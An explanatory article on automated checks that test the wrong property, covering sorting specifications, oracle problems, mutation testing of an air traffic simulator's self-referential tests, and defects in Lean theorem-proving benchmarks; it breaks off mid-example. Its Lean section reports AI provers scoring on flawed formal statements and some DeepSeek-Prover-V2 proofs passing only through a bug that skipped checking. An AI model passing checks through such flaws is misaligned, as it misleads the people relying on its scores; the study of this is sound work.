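# Detecting That an Automated Check Tests the Wrong Property

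## What an automated check decides and how it can be repeatedly wrong

An automated check is a procedure that a computer runs on a piece of work to produce a verdict, usually pass or fail. Programmers write unit tests, which run one part of a program on a chosen input and inspect the result. Companies use release gates, which block a new version of their software unless it passes. Mathematicians and engineers run proof checkers on formal proofs. AI developers compare models on benchmarks, where a program called a grader scores each attempt at a task, and they often use one language model to judge another's work.

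People use a check to find out whether work has an intended property, for instance whether a function sorts correctly or whether an AI system did what its user asked. The check computes a condition, which somebody chose because a machine could evaluate it and it seemed to track the property closely enough. Where the condition and the property differ, the check can return the same wrong verdict every time it runs.

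### Property, specification and check

A test of a sorting function shows how the intended property, the specification and the condition a check computes can differ. The intended property is what users mean by sorting: the function should return the same items it was given, in ascending order. The specification is the requirement the programmer writes down, "the output is in order". The programmer codes it as a loop that compares each item with the next, and the condition the check computes is whatever that loop does. Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011), in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, base a theory of testing on a similar distinction. They use "specification" for the ideal, true requirements of the software, as distinct from the possibly flawed requirements in any document. In their theory, a test's verdict only approximates the ideal.

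In the sorting example, the written sentence is already wrong. A function that ignores its input and returns an empty list passes, because an empty list has no neighbours that could be in the wrong order. This is a vacuous pass, meaning that nothing can violate the condition because the thing being checked is absent. A function that returns a row of zeros also passes.

Experts have made this mistake in print. An appendix to Gerhart's *Development of a Methodology for Classifying Software Errors* (1976), written with Lawrence Yelowitz, collects errors from publications that taught rigorous programming methods. Several used sorting to illustrate how to prove a program correct, and they often specified only that the output be in order. A one-line loop that sets every element to zero meets such a specification. Gerhart and Yelowitz accept proving order first and the rest separately, provided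 the author says that order is only part of sorting. A University of Washington lecture slide, *Another classic mis-specification*, illustrates the same mistake with a loop that overwrites the array with the numbers from 1 to n.

The repair is to add "and the output is a rearrangement of the input". For an input list $x$ and an output list $y$, the full condition is

$$y_i \le y_j \text{ for all } i<j, \quad\text{and}\quad \text{count}(v,y)=\text{count}(v,x)\text{ for every value } v.$$

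A correct specification can still be implemented as a wrong check. To avoid counting how often each value occurs, a programmer might compare only lengths and sums, and then [2, 2, 2] passes as the sorted form of [3, 1, 2]. The check can also go wrong if the function sorts the list in place, because the test then compares the output with itself unless it saved a copy of the original list beforehand.

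A test can also fail a correct function by adding a requirement that nobody asked for. Suppose the list holds the pairs (1, 1) and (1, 2), and the function sorts by the first number only. Either order is correct, but a test that requires (1, 1) to come first will fail a function that returns the other order. *Changing std::sort at Google's Scale and Beyond* (2022), an engineer's account of replacing the sorting routine in a widely used C++ library, shows how common such tests are. The C++ standard sort doesn't guarantee the order of equal items. To find code that relied on a particular order, the engineers shuffled each list just before the sort, which can change the result only where items tie. After dozens of runs of all the tests at Google, they counted a couple of thousand that depended on the order of ties. Fixing them took about a year. Many were golden tests, which compare today's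 output with a stored copy of an earlier output. The shuffling also exposed real bugs, especially in code that called a related function for finding the nth smallest item.

Whether a requirement about ties is too strict depends on the intended property. A stable sort keeps equal items in their original order, and Python, Java and Rust sort this way by default. If users want stability, the test that requires (1, 1) first may be right, and checking only that the output is in order and a rearrangement of the input is too weak.

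### Two kinds of error

A false acceptance is a pass for work that lacks the intended property. A false rejection is a fail for work that has it. Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey of the research, express the same pair in logic. Let $D(a)$ mean that the check accepts behaviour $a$, and let $G(a)$ mean that the behaviour really is right. Then

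$$\text{the check is sound if } D(a)\Rightarrow G(a), \qquad \text{and complete if } G(a)\Rightarrow D(a).$$

A check is unsound if it accepts incorrect behavior and incomplete if it rejects correct behavior. According to Staats and colleagues, most checks in practice aim to be complete but few are sound, because a check usually inspects only some of a program's outputs and misses any fault that appears elsewhere. They also give an example of an incomplete check, a test that requires exactly 1⅓ and so rejects a program that prints 1.3334, which is accurate enough for its users.

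*The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls the two errors "the miss" and "the false alarm". These plainer names are better than the common terms "false positive" and "false negative", which testers use in opposite senses. Baral and Offutt (2019), in *An Empirical Analysis of Blind Tests*, use "false positive" to mean a wrong pass. The makers of OASIs, an assertion-improving tool listed by Taromirad and Runeson (2023) in *A Literature Survey of Assertions in Software Testing*, use it to mean a wrong fail.

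### Repeatability is not validity

A check's repeatability is how often it gives the same verdict on the same input, and its validity is whether its verdicts follow the intended property. In a hypothetical example of the difference, a thousand programmers each submit a sorting function, and 600 of the functions sort correctly. The check tests whether the output is in order, but it also requires tied items to appear in one particular arrangement.

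| | Sorts correctly | Does not sort correctly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check passes | 480 | 240 | 720 |
| Check fails | 120 | 160 | 280 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The check accepts 240 of the 400 incorrect items, a false acceptance rate of 60%. It rejects 120 of the 600 correct items, a false rejection rate of 20%. Of the 720 items it accepts, 240 are incorrect, or one third.

Running everything again gives every submission the same verdict as before, because the submissions and inputs are the same and the loop contains nothing random. Repeatability is 100%, and the second table is identical to the first. A majority vote over a hundred runs would still pass the same 240 bad functions.

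Rerunning a check can help when its verdicts are partly random, as a language-model judge's often are, but only if the chance of the right verdict on each input exceeds one half by some real margin. Barr and colleagues include this condition in their definition of a probabilistic check. Suppose a judge is right about a particular submission 70% of the time, with independent errors. The majority of eleven runs then gives the right verdict about 92% of the time. If the judge is right only 30% of the time, the majority is right about 8% of the time, so the extra runs make the wrong verdict look settled. The loop in the sorting test is the extreme case, because its chance of giving the right verdict is zero on 360 of the submissions.

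Overall agreement in the table is 64%, which sounds better than it is, because two sets of verdicts will agree fairly often by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two sets of verdicts were unrelated but each kept its totals. From the table, $p_o=(480+160)/1000=0.64$. The check passes 72% of submissions and 60% are correct, so $p_e=0.72\times0.60+0.28\times0.40=0.544$. Therefore $\kappa=0.096/0.456\approx0.21$, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

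A check that passes everything agrees with the truth on 60% of the thousand submissions, close to the 64% above, but the formula gives it a kappa of 0. Staats and colleagues point out that an influential earlier theory of testing, by Gourlay, allows such a check because the check never rejects a correct program.

Kappa can be computed for any two sets of verdicts, so a reader has to know which two were compared. Between the first and second runs of the sorting check, kappa is exactly 1, which measures repeatability. Kappa also depends on the proportion of submissions that are correct. If 900 of the thousand submissions were correct and both error rates stayed the same, raw agreement would rise to 76% while kappa fell to about 0.13. No single figure gives all the information in the two error rates.

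### The oracle problem

The table depends on somebody knowing which 600 functions are correct, and usually nobody does, at least not without a lot of work. Testers call the part of a test that decides whether observed behaviour is correct the test oracle, a term that goes back to William Howden in 1978. The oracle problem is the difficulty of getting one. Weyuker (1982), in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, objected that much of the testing literature assumed an oracle was available when "in many cases such an oracle is pragmatically unattainable", in a passage that Taromirad and Runeson quote. The hard cases include programs "written in order to determine the answer in the first place".

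Barr and colleagues classified 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by where the verdict comes from. The largest group, 317, concerns specified oracles, which compare a program's behaviour with a formal statement of what it should do. The two-part sorting condition is a specified oracle, and it works only if its author remembers to include the second part.

Derived oracles (245 publications) base the verdict on some other artefact, such as the documentation, an independently written program or the previous version of the same program. Examples include Google's golden tests and the rule that sorting a shuffled copy of a list of numbers must give the same result as sorting the original, which can be checked without knowing the right output. A derived oracle can inherit whatever is wrong with its source. If last year's version lost duplicates, a comparison with it will fail a new version that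 correctly keeps them.

Implicit oracles (76 publications) rely on general knowledge that some events, such as crashes, are nearly always faults. They need no specification and apply to almost any program. However, they pass the function that returns zeros, because it never crashes. They may also miss faults that can cause a crash if the test inputs are small. *Changing std::sort at Google's Scale and Beyond* describes a sort with an invalid comparison rule that ran without trouble on 30 elements but could crash on 31.

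The remaining 56 publications deal with the case where no automatic oracle exists and a person has to judge the output. That person can also be wrong. In one study the survey cites, people judged whether automatically inferred statements about Java programs were true, and they misclassified half of the false ones.

### Why a faulty oracle stays silent

Running a test doesn't check whether its oracle is correct. If a team runs its sorting test ten thousand times, each run tests the sorting function, but nothing checks the verdicts of the loop that decides whether the function passed.

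People tend to discover false rejections because they investigate failing tests, but a false acceptance gives them no reason to look. In *An Empirical Study of Bugs in Test Code*, Vahabzadeh, Milani Fard and Mesbah (2015) gathered 5,556 reports of fixed test bugs from the Apache Software Foundation's open-source projects and classified a random sample of 443 by hand. In 97% of the sample, the test had failed although the program was correct. Only 15 reports, about 3%, described a test that passed when it should not have. This did not surprise the researchers, because such bugs are much harder to detect and report. The 3% therefore reflects what people noticed and is weak evidence of how many wrong passes there are.

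Of the fifteen faulty tests, six lacked an assertion (the statement that compares actual with expected results), four had a wrong one, and five never set up the situation they were meant to test. One of those five ran its database queries in a session where the test data was invisible, so every result was empty and the test passed without checking any data. When developers repaired the fifteen tests, two began to fail, and the failures pointed to bugs in the program that the faulty versions had missed.

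Baral and Offutt deliberately looked for tests that passed when they should have failed. They took programs with known faults and tests written by other people, replaced each test's oracle with their own, which inspected the program's entire output, and compared the two verdicts. In their first study, 93 tests made a program produce wrong output, and 28 of those (30%) passed anyway. Tests by full-time professional testers had the highest share of wrong passes, 9 of 17, but the groups were too small to support a firm conclusion. In later studies the share ranged from 39% to 95%. These percentages have a different base from the 3% of bug reports, so the ratio between them is not meaningful, but the contrast fits the idea that silent errors are common and seldom reported.

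### Known-answer controls

Baral and Offutt had a set of cases in which the right verdict was already known, which an ordinary test run lacks. A known-answer control is an input whose correct verdict someone has established independently, used to see whether a check returns that verdict. Mutation testing applies the idea to a whole test suite by planting small deliberate faults in a program and counting how many the tests catch.

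Gerhart and Yelowitz proposed an early version for specifications, "the absurd program test". Under this test, a specification is inadequate if the shortest program that satisfies it plainly does not do the job. They told of a professor who asked students to generate a magic square, a grid whose rows, columns and diagonals all have the same sum, but forgot to require that the grid contain the numbers from 1 to N². One student handed in a program that filled the grid with zeros. Gerhart had left out the same requirement in a published proof.

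For the sorting check, a person can write the control outputs by hand. In the table below, the input is [2, 1a, 1b]. Items 1a and 1b are different but have equal rank, and the users do not care about the order of ties. The last column is a golden test whose stored output is [1a, 1b, 2].

| Output given to the check | Correct verdict | Order only | Order and rearrangement | Match with stored output |
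|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1a, 1b, 2] | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| [1b, 1a, 2] | pass | pass | pass | **fail** |
| [ ] | fail | **pass** | fail | fail |
| [0, 0, 0] | fail | **pass** | fail | fail |
| [1a, 2, 2] | fail | **pass** | fail | fail |
| [2, 1a, 1b] | fail | fail | fail | fail |

The wrong verdicts are in bold. Both kinds of control are necessary because a check that passes everything would get the first two rows right, and one that fails everything would get the other four right. The correct verdicts must also come from a source other than the check or the program under test. If a programmer fills them in by running the existing code, the controls will confirm whatever the code does.

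The shortcut that compares lengths and sums, combined with the order test, gives the right verdict in all six rows of the table, but it would also pass the incorrect output [0, 2, 2].

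## A flight simulator whose tests took their expected values from the code

An aircraft waiting to land flies a holding pattern, a racetrack-shaped loop over a chosen point called the fix. In SECTOR, an air traffic control simulator, one aircraft flew a stable, well-shaped racetrack 8.5 nautical miles from its fix and never crossed the fix. All the tests passed. The tests for holding patterns checked only the order of the racetrack's legs, not the aircraft's position. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) describes this failure and the search for other blind spots that followed.

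Canedo, who had written both the simulator and its tests, responded to this bug and another by adding 12 suites of property-based tests. An ordinary test runs the program on one example and compares the result with an expected answer. A property-based test generates many random inputs and checks a rule that should hold for all of them, such as that a holding pattern is about the right width. The suites ran 9,870 generated scenarios in about 1.4 seconds.

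These tests also passed, but that didn't show whether they would fail if the code were wrong. Canedo had already tried a small known-answer control, running each property against one deliberate fault. However, the same person had written the property and chosen the fault, and someone who overlooks a kind of error when writing a test will probably overlook it again when choosing a fault. Canedo therefore had a program choose the faults.

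### How mutation testing works

Mutation testing starts with code that passes all its tests. A tool makes many copies of the code, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a reversed condition or a plus sign in place of a minus. SECTOR's holding-pattern code sets a maximum speed of 200 knots up to 6,000 feet, 230 knots up to 14,000 feet and 265 knots above that. One mutant replaces "at or below 14,000" with "below 14,000", so it gives the wrong speed only at exactly 14,000 feet.

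The tool then runs the tests on each mutant. If at least one test fails, the tests have detected the mutant (testers say "killed"). If they all pass, the mutant survives. Canedo's tool also counts a mutant as detected if it makes the tests run past a time limit, and it counts mutants in code that no test runs as undetected:

$$\text{mutation score}=\frac{\text{detected}}{\text{detected}+\text{survived}+\text{never run}}$$

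Some mutants survive because they don't change the program's behaviour. In SECTOR, one mutant subtracts 180 degrees from a heading where the original adds 180. Both give the same heading once the program converts the result to the usual range, so no test could tell them apart. Testers call these equivalent mutants, and they make a good test suite look worse than it is. No algorithm can find all of them. *Hybrid Fault-Driven Mutation Testing for Python* (2026) follows the usual practice of inspecting a sample of the survivors by hand.

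Canedo did this for 30 of the 165 mutants that survived every test of the simulator's collision-avoidance code. At first, six of the 30 seemed impossible to detect, four of them because they differed from the original code only at exact values that seemed unlikely to occur. Canedo then wrote a test for each of those four, and each test detected its mutant. Two of the 30 were equivalent to the original code, and the other 28 revealed real gaps in the tests.

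Testers can also avoid equivalent mutants by writing each mutant by hand. *Etna* (2026), a platform for comparing property-testing tools, does this to ensure that every mutant violates the property. That makes sense when the property is sound and the goal is to measure how well a tool generates inputs. It would have been less useful for SECTOR, where the property itself was in doubt.

### The turn-radius test

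A holding pattern is twice as wide as the radius of the aircraft's turns. For an aircraft flying at speed $v$ with bank angle $\varphi$, the rate of turn is $\omega = g\tan\varphi / v$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The radius is therefore

$$r=\frac{v}{\omega}=\frac{v^2}{g\tan\varphi}.$$

Suppose a mutant makes an aircraft hold at 200 knots when it should hold at 230. At the same bank angle, the turn radius shrinks to $(200/230)^2\approx0.76$ of its correct value, so the pattern is 24% too narrow. SECTOR's test allowed an error of 6% either way, so it should have failed.

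The test passed because it calculated the expected width by calling the simulator's own turn-radius function with the aircraft's actual speed. With the mutant in place, that speed was 200 knots, so the expected width also shrank to 0.76 of its correct value.

The same thing happens with any fault that changes both sides in proportion. Let $m$ be the measured width and $e$ the expected width, and let the test pass when $m/e$ lies between 0.94 and 1.06. If a fault multiplies both by $k$, then

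$$\frac{km}{ke}=\frac{m}{e},$$

and the verdict stays the same. No generated input can reveal the fault, however many the test tries. The holding tests passed on all 29 changes that Canedo made to the simulator's core in one month. When Canedo reran two other suites ten times with fresh random inputs, they detected the same number of mutants every time. The suites were highly repeatable, which was no help in finding faults they couldn't see.

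To repair the test, Canedo computed the expected width separately, using the published holding speed for the aircraft's altitude. The mutant's pattern is then 0.76 times as wide as expected, well below the limit of 0.94, and the test fails as it should.

A golden test also takes its expected value from the code, but it stores that value, so it can detect a fault introduced later but not one that was already there when the programmer saved the value. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta, 2025) calls this failure to detect existing faults the "Regression Only Trap". Tools that generate tests often treat the program's current behaviour as correct, and such tests have to pass on the current version, bugs included. The holding test missed more than a golden test would, because it recomputed its expected value on every run and so missed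 new speed faults as well as old ones.

### Four routes from the code to the verdict

Canedo describes four ways in which the code under test can influence its own test results. It can supply the expected value, as the turn-radius function did. It can set the width of the tolerance band, so that a fault might loosen the test. It can supply a conditioning variable, which is a quantity, such as the aircraft's speed, at which the test evaluates its expectation. It can also help generate the scenario, for example by deciding where the aircraft starts. Earlier writing on poor test design had described only the first of these, and Canedo found no study that had measured how much harm it did.

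A search of the 12 suites found six places, across three suites, where a test relied on a value from the code it was testing. None involved the tolerance band. Canedo replaced each value with an independent one and counted how many more mutants the tests detected.

| Value taken from the code | Role in the test | Extra mutants detected after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-radius function | Expected width of the pattern | 1 |
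| Turn-radius function | Placing the aircraft | 0 |
| Aircraft's actual speed | Conditioning variable for the expected width | 8 |
| Outbound-leg time | Upper limit with several minutes of slack | 0 |
| Shared angle function | Measuring the result | 0 |
| Aircraft's vertical speed | Deciding whether to expect a terrain alert | 3 |

Two of the six account for 11 of the 12 extra mutants. Canedo concludes that borrowing a value from the code is harmful when that value sets the size of the comparison and a fault changes both sides together. If the limit is loose, or if another test already covers the same quantity, the borrowed value may do no harm, so counting borrowed values alone would exaggerate the problem.

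The terrain alert shows that it also matters which code the test is supposed to check. The test expected an alert whenever the aircraft's vertical speed was negative, and the simulator used the same vertical speed to trigger the alert. Canedo first planted faults only in the alert code, and the original test and a repaired version detected the same 21 of 57 mutants. Canedo then added mutants of the code that computes vertical speed. The repaired test detected three more mutants than the original, all in the added code, including one that made an aircraft descend when its instructions were to climb. The original test was independent of the alert code, but it relied on the code that computes vertical speed.

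### What the tests detected

Canedo ran the property-based tests and the older hand-written tests separately on mutants of four parts of the simulator. The "eligibility timer" in the table keeps an aircraft eligible for an approach when it fails a geometric condition only briefly.

| Part of the simulator | Mutants | Both kinds of test | Property-based only | Hand-written only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
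| Holding geometry | 44 | 12 | 0 | 21 | 11 |
| Eligibility timer | 19 | 17 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Angle arithmetic | 50 | 40 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Collision avoidance | 253 | 51 | 2 | 35 | 165 |
| Total | 366 | 120 | 3 | 64 | 179 |

The property-based tests added only 3 detected mutants out of 366, but in some places they had little room to improve on the hand-written tests. For angle arithmetic, for example, the hand-written tests had already detected every mutant except two equivalent ones. The low total therefore doesn't measure the harm done by taking expected values from the code. To measure that, Canedo kept the mutants and the number of tests fixed and changed only where the expected values came from.

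Holding geometry had 46 mutants before Canedo merged duplicates. The original property-based tests detected 12 of them, or 26.09%. Replacing the turn-radius function raised the number to 13. Replacing the aircraft's actual speed with the published speed raised it to 21, or 45.65%, without adding any assertions. To check this result, Canedo left the speed in place and added an assertion about speed. This detected the same eight additional mutants, and combining the two repairs detected no more. The eight had evidently survived because the tests couldn't detect a wrong speed.

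The eight mutants amount to roughly one fault, though, because they are all on three lines of code and the same three tests detect every one of them. The hand-written tests already caught seven of the eight. They missed the mutant at exactly 14,000 feet, which the repaired test detected because it generates altitudes in whole thousands. Taking expected values from the code explains only part of the low score, because 15 of the 32 distinct mutants that originally survived the property-based tests were in functions those tests never called.

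Canedo then tried the reverse experiment on the healthy tests of the eligibility timer. The timer should drop an aircraft's eligibility once the aircraft has failed the condition for four seconds. The original test counted the seconds itself and compared the total with a constant that no mutant could alter, because it was defined outside the mutated lines. Canedo made the test read the total from the simulator's own timer instead. A reviewer might well welcome this change because it removes duplicate work. The tests then detected 14 of the 19 mutants, down from 18. Canedo had predicted the drop in writing, but had named only two of the four mutants that were no longer detected.

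A third version of the timer test compared the simulator with a separate, simplified model of the timer and detected the same 18 mutants as the original. A separate model is one way to get independent expected values, but here constants from outside the mutated code worked just as well.

One drawback of the repair is that Canedo's new helper code repeats the published holding speeds, so a change to the rules would need an edit in two places. Rwemalika and colleagues advise, in a published guideline that Canedo discusses, that expected values should be constants and that tests should not compute them. Following this guideline literally would undo the repair. The guideline makes tests easier to maintain, but here it would also have made them worse at finding faults.

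### Bugs in collision avoidance

The mutants that survived both kinds of test also showed where to look for real bugs. When two aircraft come too close, a collision-avoidance system should tell one to climb and the other to descend. No test in SECTOR checked this, and when Canedo wrote one, it failed on the version already in use. A late step in the program changed the instruction to "climb" for any aircraft on its final approach, so two approaching aircraft would both climb and stay just as close.

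The simulator's logs did not show this, so anyone who used them to check the system would have found no problem. The program logged the instructions before the late step changed them, so all 147 recorded events showed the two aircraft with opposite instructions.

Canedo found a second bug while reading the aviation guidance to write a better test. When neither choice was clearly better, the program sent the lower aircraft up through the altitude of the higher one. The new test checked that the two aircraft got opposite instructions, so it couldn't catch this bug, because one aircraft was still climbing and the other descending. Reversing which aircraft climbed in these cases left all 3,824 existing tests passing.

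### Why coverage rates such a test as sound

Programmers often judge tests by coverage, the percentage of the code that the tests run. Hossain and Dwyer (2022), in *Oracle-based Test Adequacy Metrics*, list four conditions for detecting a fault. The test must run the faulty code, the fault must corrupt the program's internal state, the corruption must reach the output, and the oracle must check that output and reject it. Ordinary coverage measures only whether the code ran, so a test suite with no assertions can reach 100%.

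In *Checked coverage*, Schuler and Zeller (2013) define a stricter measure that counts a statement only if it influenced a value that an assertion checked. Their tool starts at the assertion and works backwards through the run, collecting each statement that supplied data or decided which branch the program took. In one open-source library, they found a test that ran 83% of a parser's statements but had 0% checked coverage because it never examined the parser's output.

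Adding an assertion that the parser's result was not null raised checked coverage to 65%, even though that assertion would accept nearly any wrong result. Checked coverage is good at finding results that no assertion checks, but it is a poor guide to whether an assertion would reject a wrong result.

SECTOR's holding test does well on this measure for the same reason. The code that chooses the speed influences the measured width, and the assertion checks that width, so the code counts as checked. The code also influences the expected width, which is the flaw in the test, but the backward trace counts this as one more link to the assertion. Canedo points out that every coverage measure in Hossain and Dwyer's survey shares this weakness. Vacuity detection, a related technique from formal verification, does not flag such a test either.

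Deleting code is a more direct way to find out whether a test checks it than tracing the code's influence. *Where Tests Fall Short* (Maton, Kapfhammer and McMinn, 2026) gives the example of a function that builds an opening tag, some content and a closing tag, with a test that checks only for the closing tag. A trace like Schuler and Zeller's would mark every statement the test runs here as checked, but the test would still pass if a programmer deleted the line that adds the content.

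Maton and colleagues compared the methods on 30 Java classes. One method, deletion, removed or replaced statements one at a time and flagged a statement if no test then failed. The tests detected a median of 32% of mutants in the code it flagged, compared with 76% in the code flagged by checked coverage, so deletion was better at finding poorly tested code. It was also faster, taking a median of about 20 seconds per class, compared with 273 seconds for checked coverage. Deletion is a coarse form of mutation testing, and because it checks whether the verdict changes, it could in principle expose a test like SECTOR's.

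### Assertions that never run

A test can also pass because its assertion never runs. Researchers call such tests rotten green tests, after the green mark that testing tools show for a pass. *Rotten Green Tests* (Delplanque, Ducasse and colleagues, 2019) reports 294 of them among 19,905 tests from mature projects in the programming language Pharo. Some had gone unnoticed for at least five years.

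*RTj* (2019), which describes a detection tool for Java, reports 427 more. In one, the assertion is inside a loop over a list that is always empty. In another, from the data-processing system Apache Flink, the assertion is behind a condition that is never true. *Rotten green tests in Java, Pharo and Python* (Aranega, Delplanque and colleagues, 2021) reports real bugs that such tests had hidden in Pharo and Python programs.

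A tool can find most of these tests by recording which assertions run, though it raises false alarms for assertions meant to run only under certain conditions. This wouldn't have helped with SECTOR, whose holding assertions ran every time and compared two real numbers. Finding the problem there required knowing where the expected number came from. According to Canedo, a tool could work out much of this by following imports and function calls, without running anything, but none of the test-checking tools in Canedo's search did so. A person still had to read each test to decide whether taking the expected value from the code did harm.

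### Searching for weak assertions

Mutants can also guide the repair of an assertion. *An Empirical Validation of Oracle Improvement* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2019) evaluates OASIs, a tool that looks for false rejections and false acceptances. To find a false rejection, it searches for an input that makes an assertion fail although the program is behaving correctly. To find a false acceptance, it searches for a mutant that changes a value visible at the assertion without changing the assertion's verdict. Requiring a visible change excludes equivalent mutants.

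One of their examples is a function that returns the larger of two numbers, with an assertion that the result is at least as large as both. OASIs found a mutant that returns 1 for the inputs −1 and −110. The assertion passes because 1 is larger than both inputs, even though it equals neither. Requiring the result to equal one of the inputs fixes this. The sorting specification was missing a similar requirement.

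In an earlier trial, one of the researchers used the tool to improve assertions in several Java projects. The average mutation score rose from 50.1% to 98.4%, and the work uncovered four real bugs in a widely used mathematics library. The scores probably overstate the improvement, since the researcher used mutants both to guide the changes and to measure them.

People do this poorly without help. Jahangirova and colleagues asked 33 master's students and 6 professional developers whether given assertions could wrongly fail, could wrongly pass, or had neither problem. The participants answered correctly 29% of the time, incorrectly 49%, and "don't know" the rest. Excluding the "don't know" answers, they were right about 37% of the time, barely better than the one third expected from guessing. The professionals did better, getting roughly 48% of all their answers right, but there were only six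 of them.

The tool helped only modestly in a study of 29 other participants. Those with the tool fully corrected 33% of their assertions, compared with 21% for those without it. A likely reason is that it is often hard to work out from a surviving mutant how to improve the test, as *State Field Coverage* (2025) notes in proposing a measure of test quality that takes less computation. *GAssert* (2021) describes a tool that tries to rewrite assertions automatically.

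OASIs's test for false acceptances fits the SECTOR case well, because the mutant changed the width of the holding pattern and the assertion's verdict stayed the same. But somebody still has to know what the program should do. If a developer trying to improve an assertion makes it match faulty code, the new assertion will fail when someone fixes the fault.

### Other projects and the limits of one simulator

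Ravi and Coblenz (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, ran mutation testing on 40 projects and found that the average property-based test detected about 50 times as many mutants as the average unit test. In SECTOR, property-based tests detected between 6 and 33 times as many mutants per test as unit tests, so its results don't show that property-based tests are generally weak.

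Projects usually have many more unit tests than property-based tests, so unit tests find more mutants in total. By Canedo's account of the same study, unit tests found 1,365 of the 1,610 mutants that either kind detected, and property-based tests found 467. Property-based tests must have found the 245 that unit tests missed, or about 15% of the total. In SECTOR the corresponding figure was 3 of 187, or less than 2%. The larger gain in Ravi and Coblenz's projects suggests that the small gain in SECTOR had more to do with that program and its tests than with property-based testing.

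Ravi and Coblenz also found that 76% of the mutants their property-based tests detected were caught within the first 20 random inputs. Running such tests for longer brings diminishing returns, even when their expectations are correct.

All of Canedo's measurements come from one simulator, and one person wrote the program and both sets of tests and designed the study. For the holding code, the same language model helped to write the program and both sets of tests, which may have made shared mistakes more likely. These limits don't affect the algebraic result that a comparison can't detect a fault that multiplies both sides by the same amount. But how often programmers write such tests, and how many faults get through, could be quite different elsewhere. Canedo published the mutation results, so others can recompute the figures, but they can't rerun the experiments because the simulator is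 not public.

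## Formal proofs of the wrong statement

SECTOR's property-based tests ran thousands of scenarios, but a formal proof can cover every possible input. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or an AI system states a theorem in a formal language and then writes a proof of it. A small program called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem follows from Lean's axioms and definitions.

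The kernel doesn't check whether the theorem means what its author intended. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) gives a small example. Someone who tries to formalize "3/2 = 1.5" without specifying the kind of number may get natural numbers, for which Lean's division rounds down. The formal statement then becomes 3/2 = 1, and Lean accepts a proof of it.

This matters for measuring AI systems because the usual benchmarks for theorem proving consist of textbook and competition problems translated into Lean. A system scores a point when Lean accepts its proof. It can therefore score without proving the original statement if the translation is easier, and no system can score if the translation is false.

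The kernel's check of a proof against the formal statement is very reliable, provided that the proof reaches the kernel. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0, since fixed, where a proof-search command could report success while Lean silently dropped the theorem without checking it. At least three proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model trained to write Lean proofs, depended on this bug.

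### An audit of five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five widely used benchmarks: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. Several exist in more than one version because researchers have updated them for newer releases of Lean or corrected them. The audit covered 13 versions with 10,318 problems, counting copies separately. Automated checkers produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them with a machine-checkable certificate. The table shows seven versions.

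| Version | Problems | Findings | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath, full set | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet, original | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| ProofNet, corrected by people | 371 | 67 | 1 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |
| miniF2F, early Lean 4 version | 488 | 79 | 13 |
| miniF2F, later state of that version | 488 | 135 | 6 |

These counts aren't error rates. Most findings are warnings about an expression that could go wrong, such as a division where the checker couldn't prove that the divisor is never zero. The researchers labelled 55 warnings from ProverBench by hand and found 13 false alarms. One corrected edition of miniF2F also appears twice among the 13 versions, because two groups distribute it with different training and test splits.

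About half of the 398 certified findings seem to come from the 199 axioms in ProverBench, which are statements that a file assumes without proof. Such an axiom doesn't belong in a benchmark, because a solver could cite it instead of proving anything, but it may still be true. The checkers found counterexamples in 79 cases.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested how defects affect scores by correcting 20 unprovable formal statements by hand and running two AI provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the originals. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three of the corrected versions, and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. Unprovable statements therefore lower scores, though the effect here was small because most of the corrected problems were still too hard for these models.

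Other defects raise scores. The original ProofNet contains statements weaker than the textbook exercises, and the provers' pass rates fell when the researchers switched to the corrected version. Defects that raise scores can partly offset those that lower them within one benchmark, so a plausible total score is not evidence that the individual verdicts are right.

### Three defective statements

One ProofNet problem, from a linear algebra textbook by Sheldon Axler, concerns a linear map $T$ from a finite-dimensional space $V$ to a space $W$. The exercise is to show that $V$ has a subspace $U$ that shares only the zero vector with the null space of $T$ (the vectors that $T$ sends to zero) and whose image under $T$ is the whole range of $T$. The Lean version omits the assumption that $V$ is finite-dimensional.

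Ammanamanchi and colleagues call this condition essential, but the theorem is true without it. By the axiom of choice, which Lean accepts as standard, every subspace has a complement. Let $U$ be a complement of the null space. Every $v$ in $V$ is then a sum $u+n$ with $u$ in $U$ and $Tn=0$, so

$$Tv = Tu + Tn = Tu,$$

and $U$ already gives the whole range. The Lean statement is more general than the exercise, and anyone who proves it has also proved the exercise. The translation is still unfaithful, since a solver can no longer use a finite basis, but it isn't false or too weak.

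Dropping a hypothesis makes a theorem stronger, and the stronger statement can be false. In one CombiBench problem, the midpoint of every pair of 997 points in a plane is coloured red, and the task is to prove that there are at least 1,991 red points. The first Lean version didn't require the 997 points to be different. If they all coincide, there is only one red point, so the statement was false. CombiBench's maintainers later added the missing condition.

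The next defect comes from subtraction. In Lean, subtracting one natural number from another has to return a natural number, so 2 − 3 = 0. A FormalMath problem asks how two sets are related, where $a$ and $b$ are positive integers:

$$M=\{a^2+1\},\qquad N=\{b^2-4b+5\}.$$

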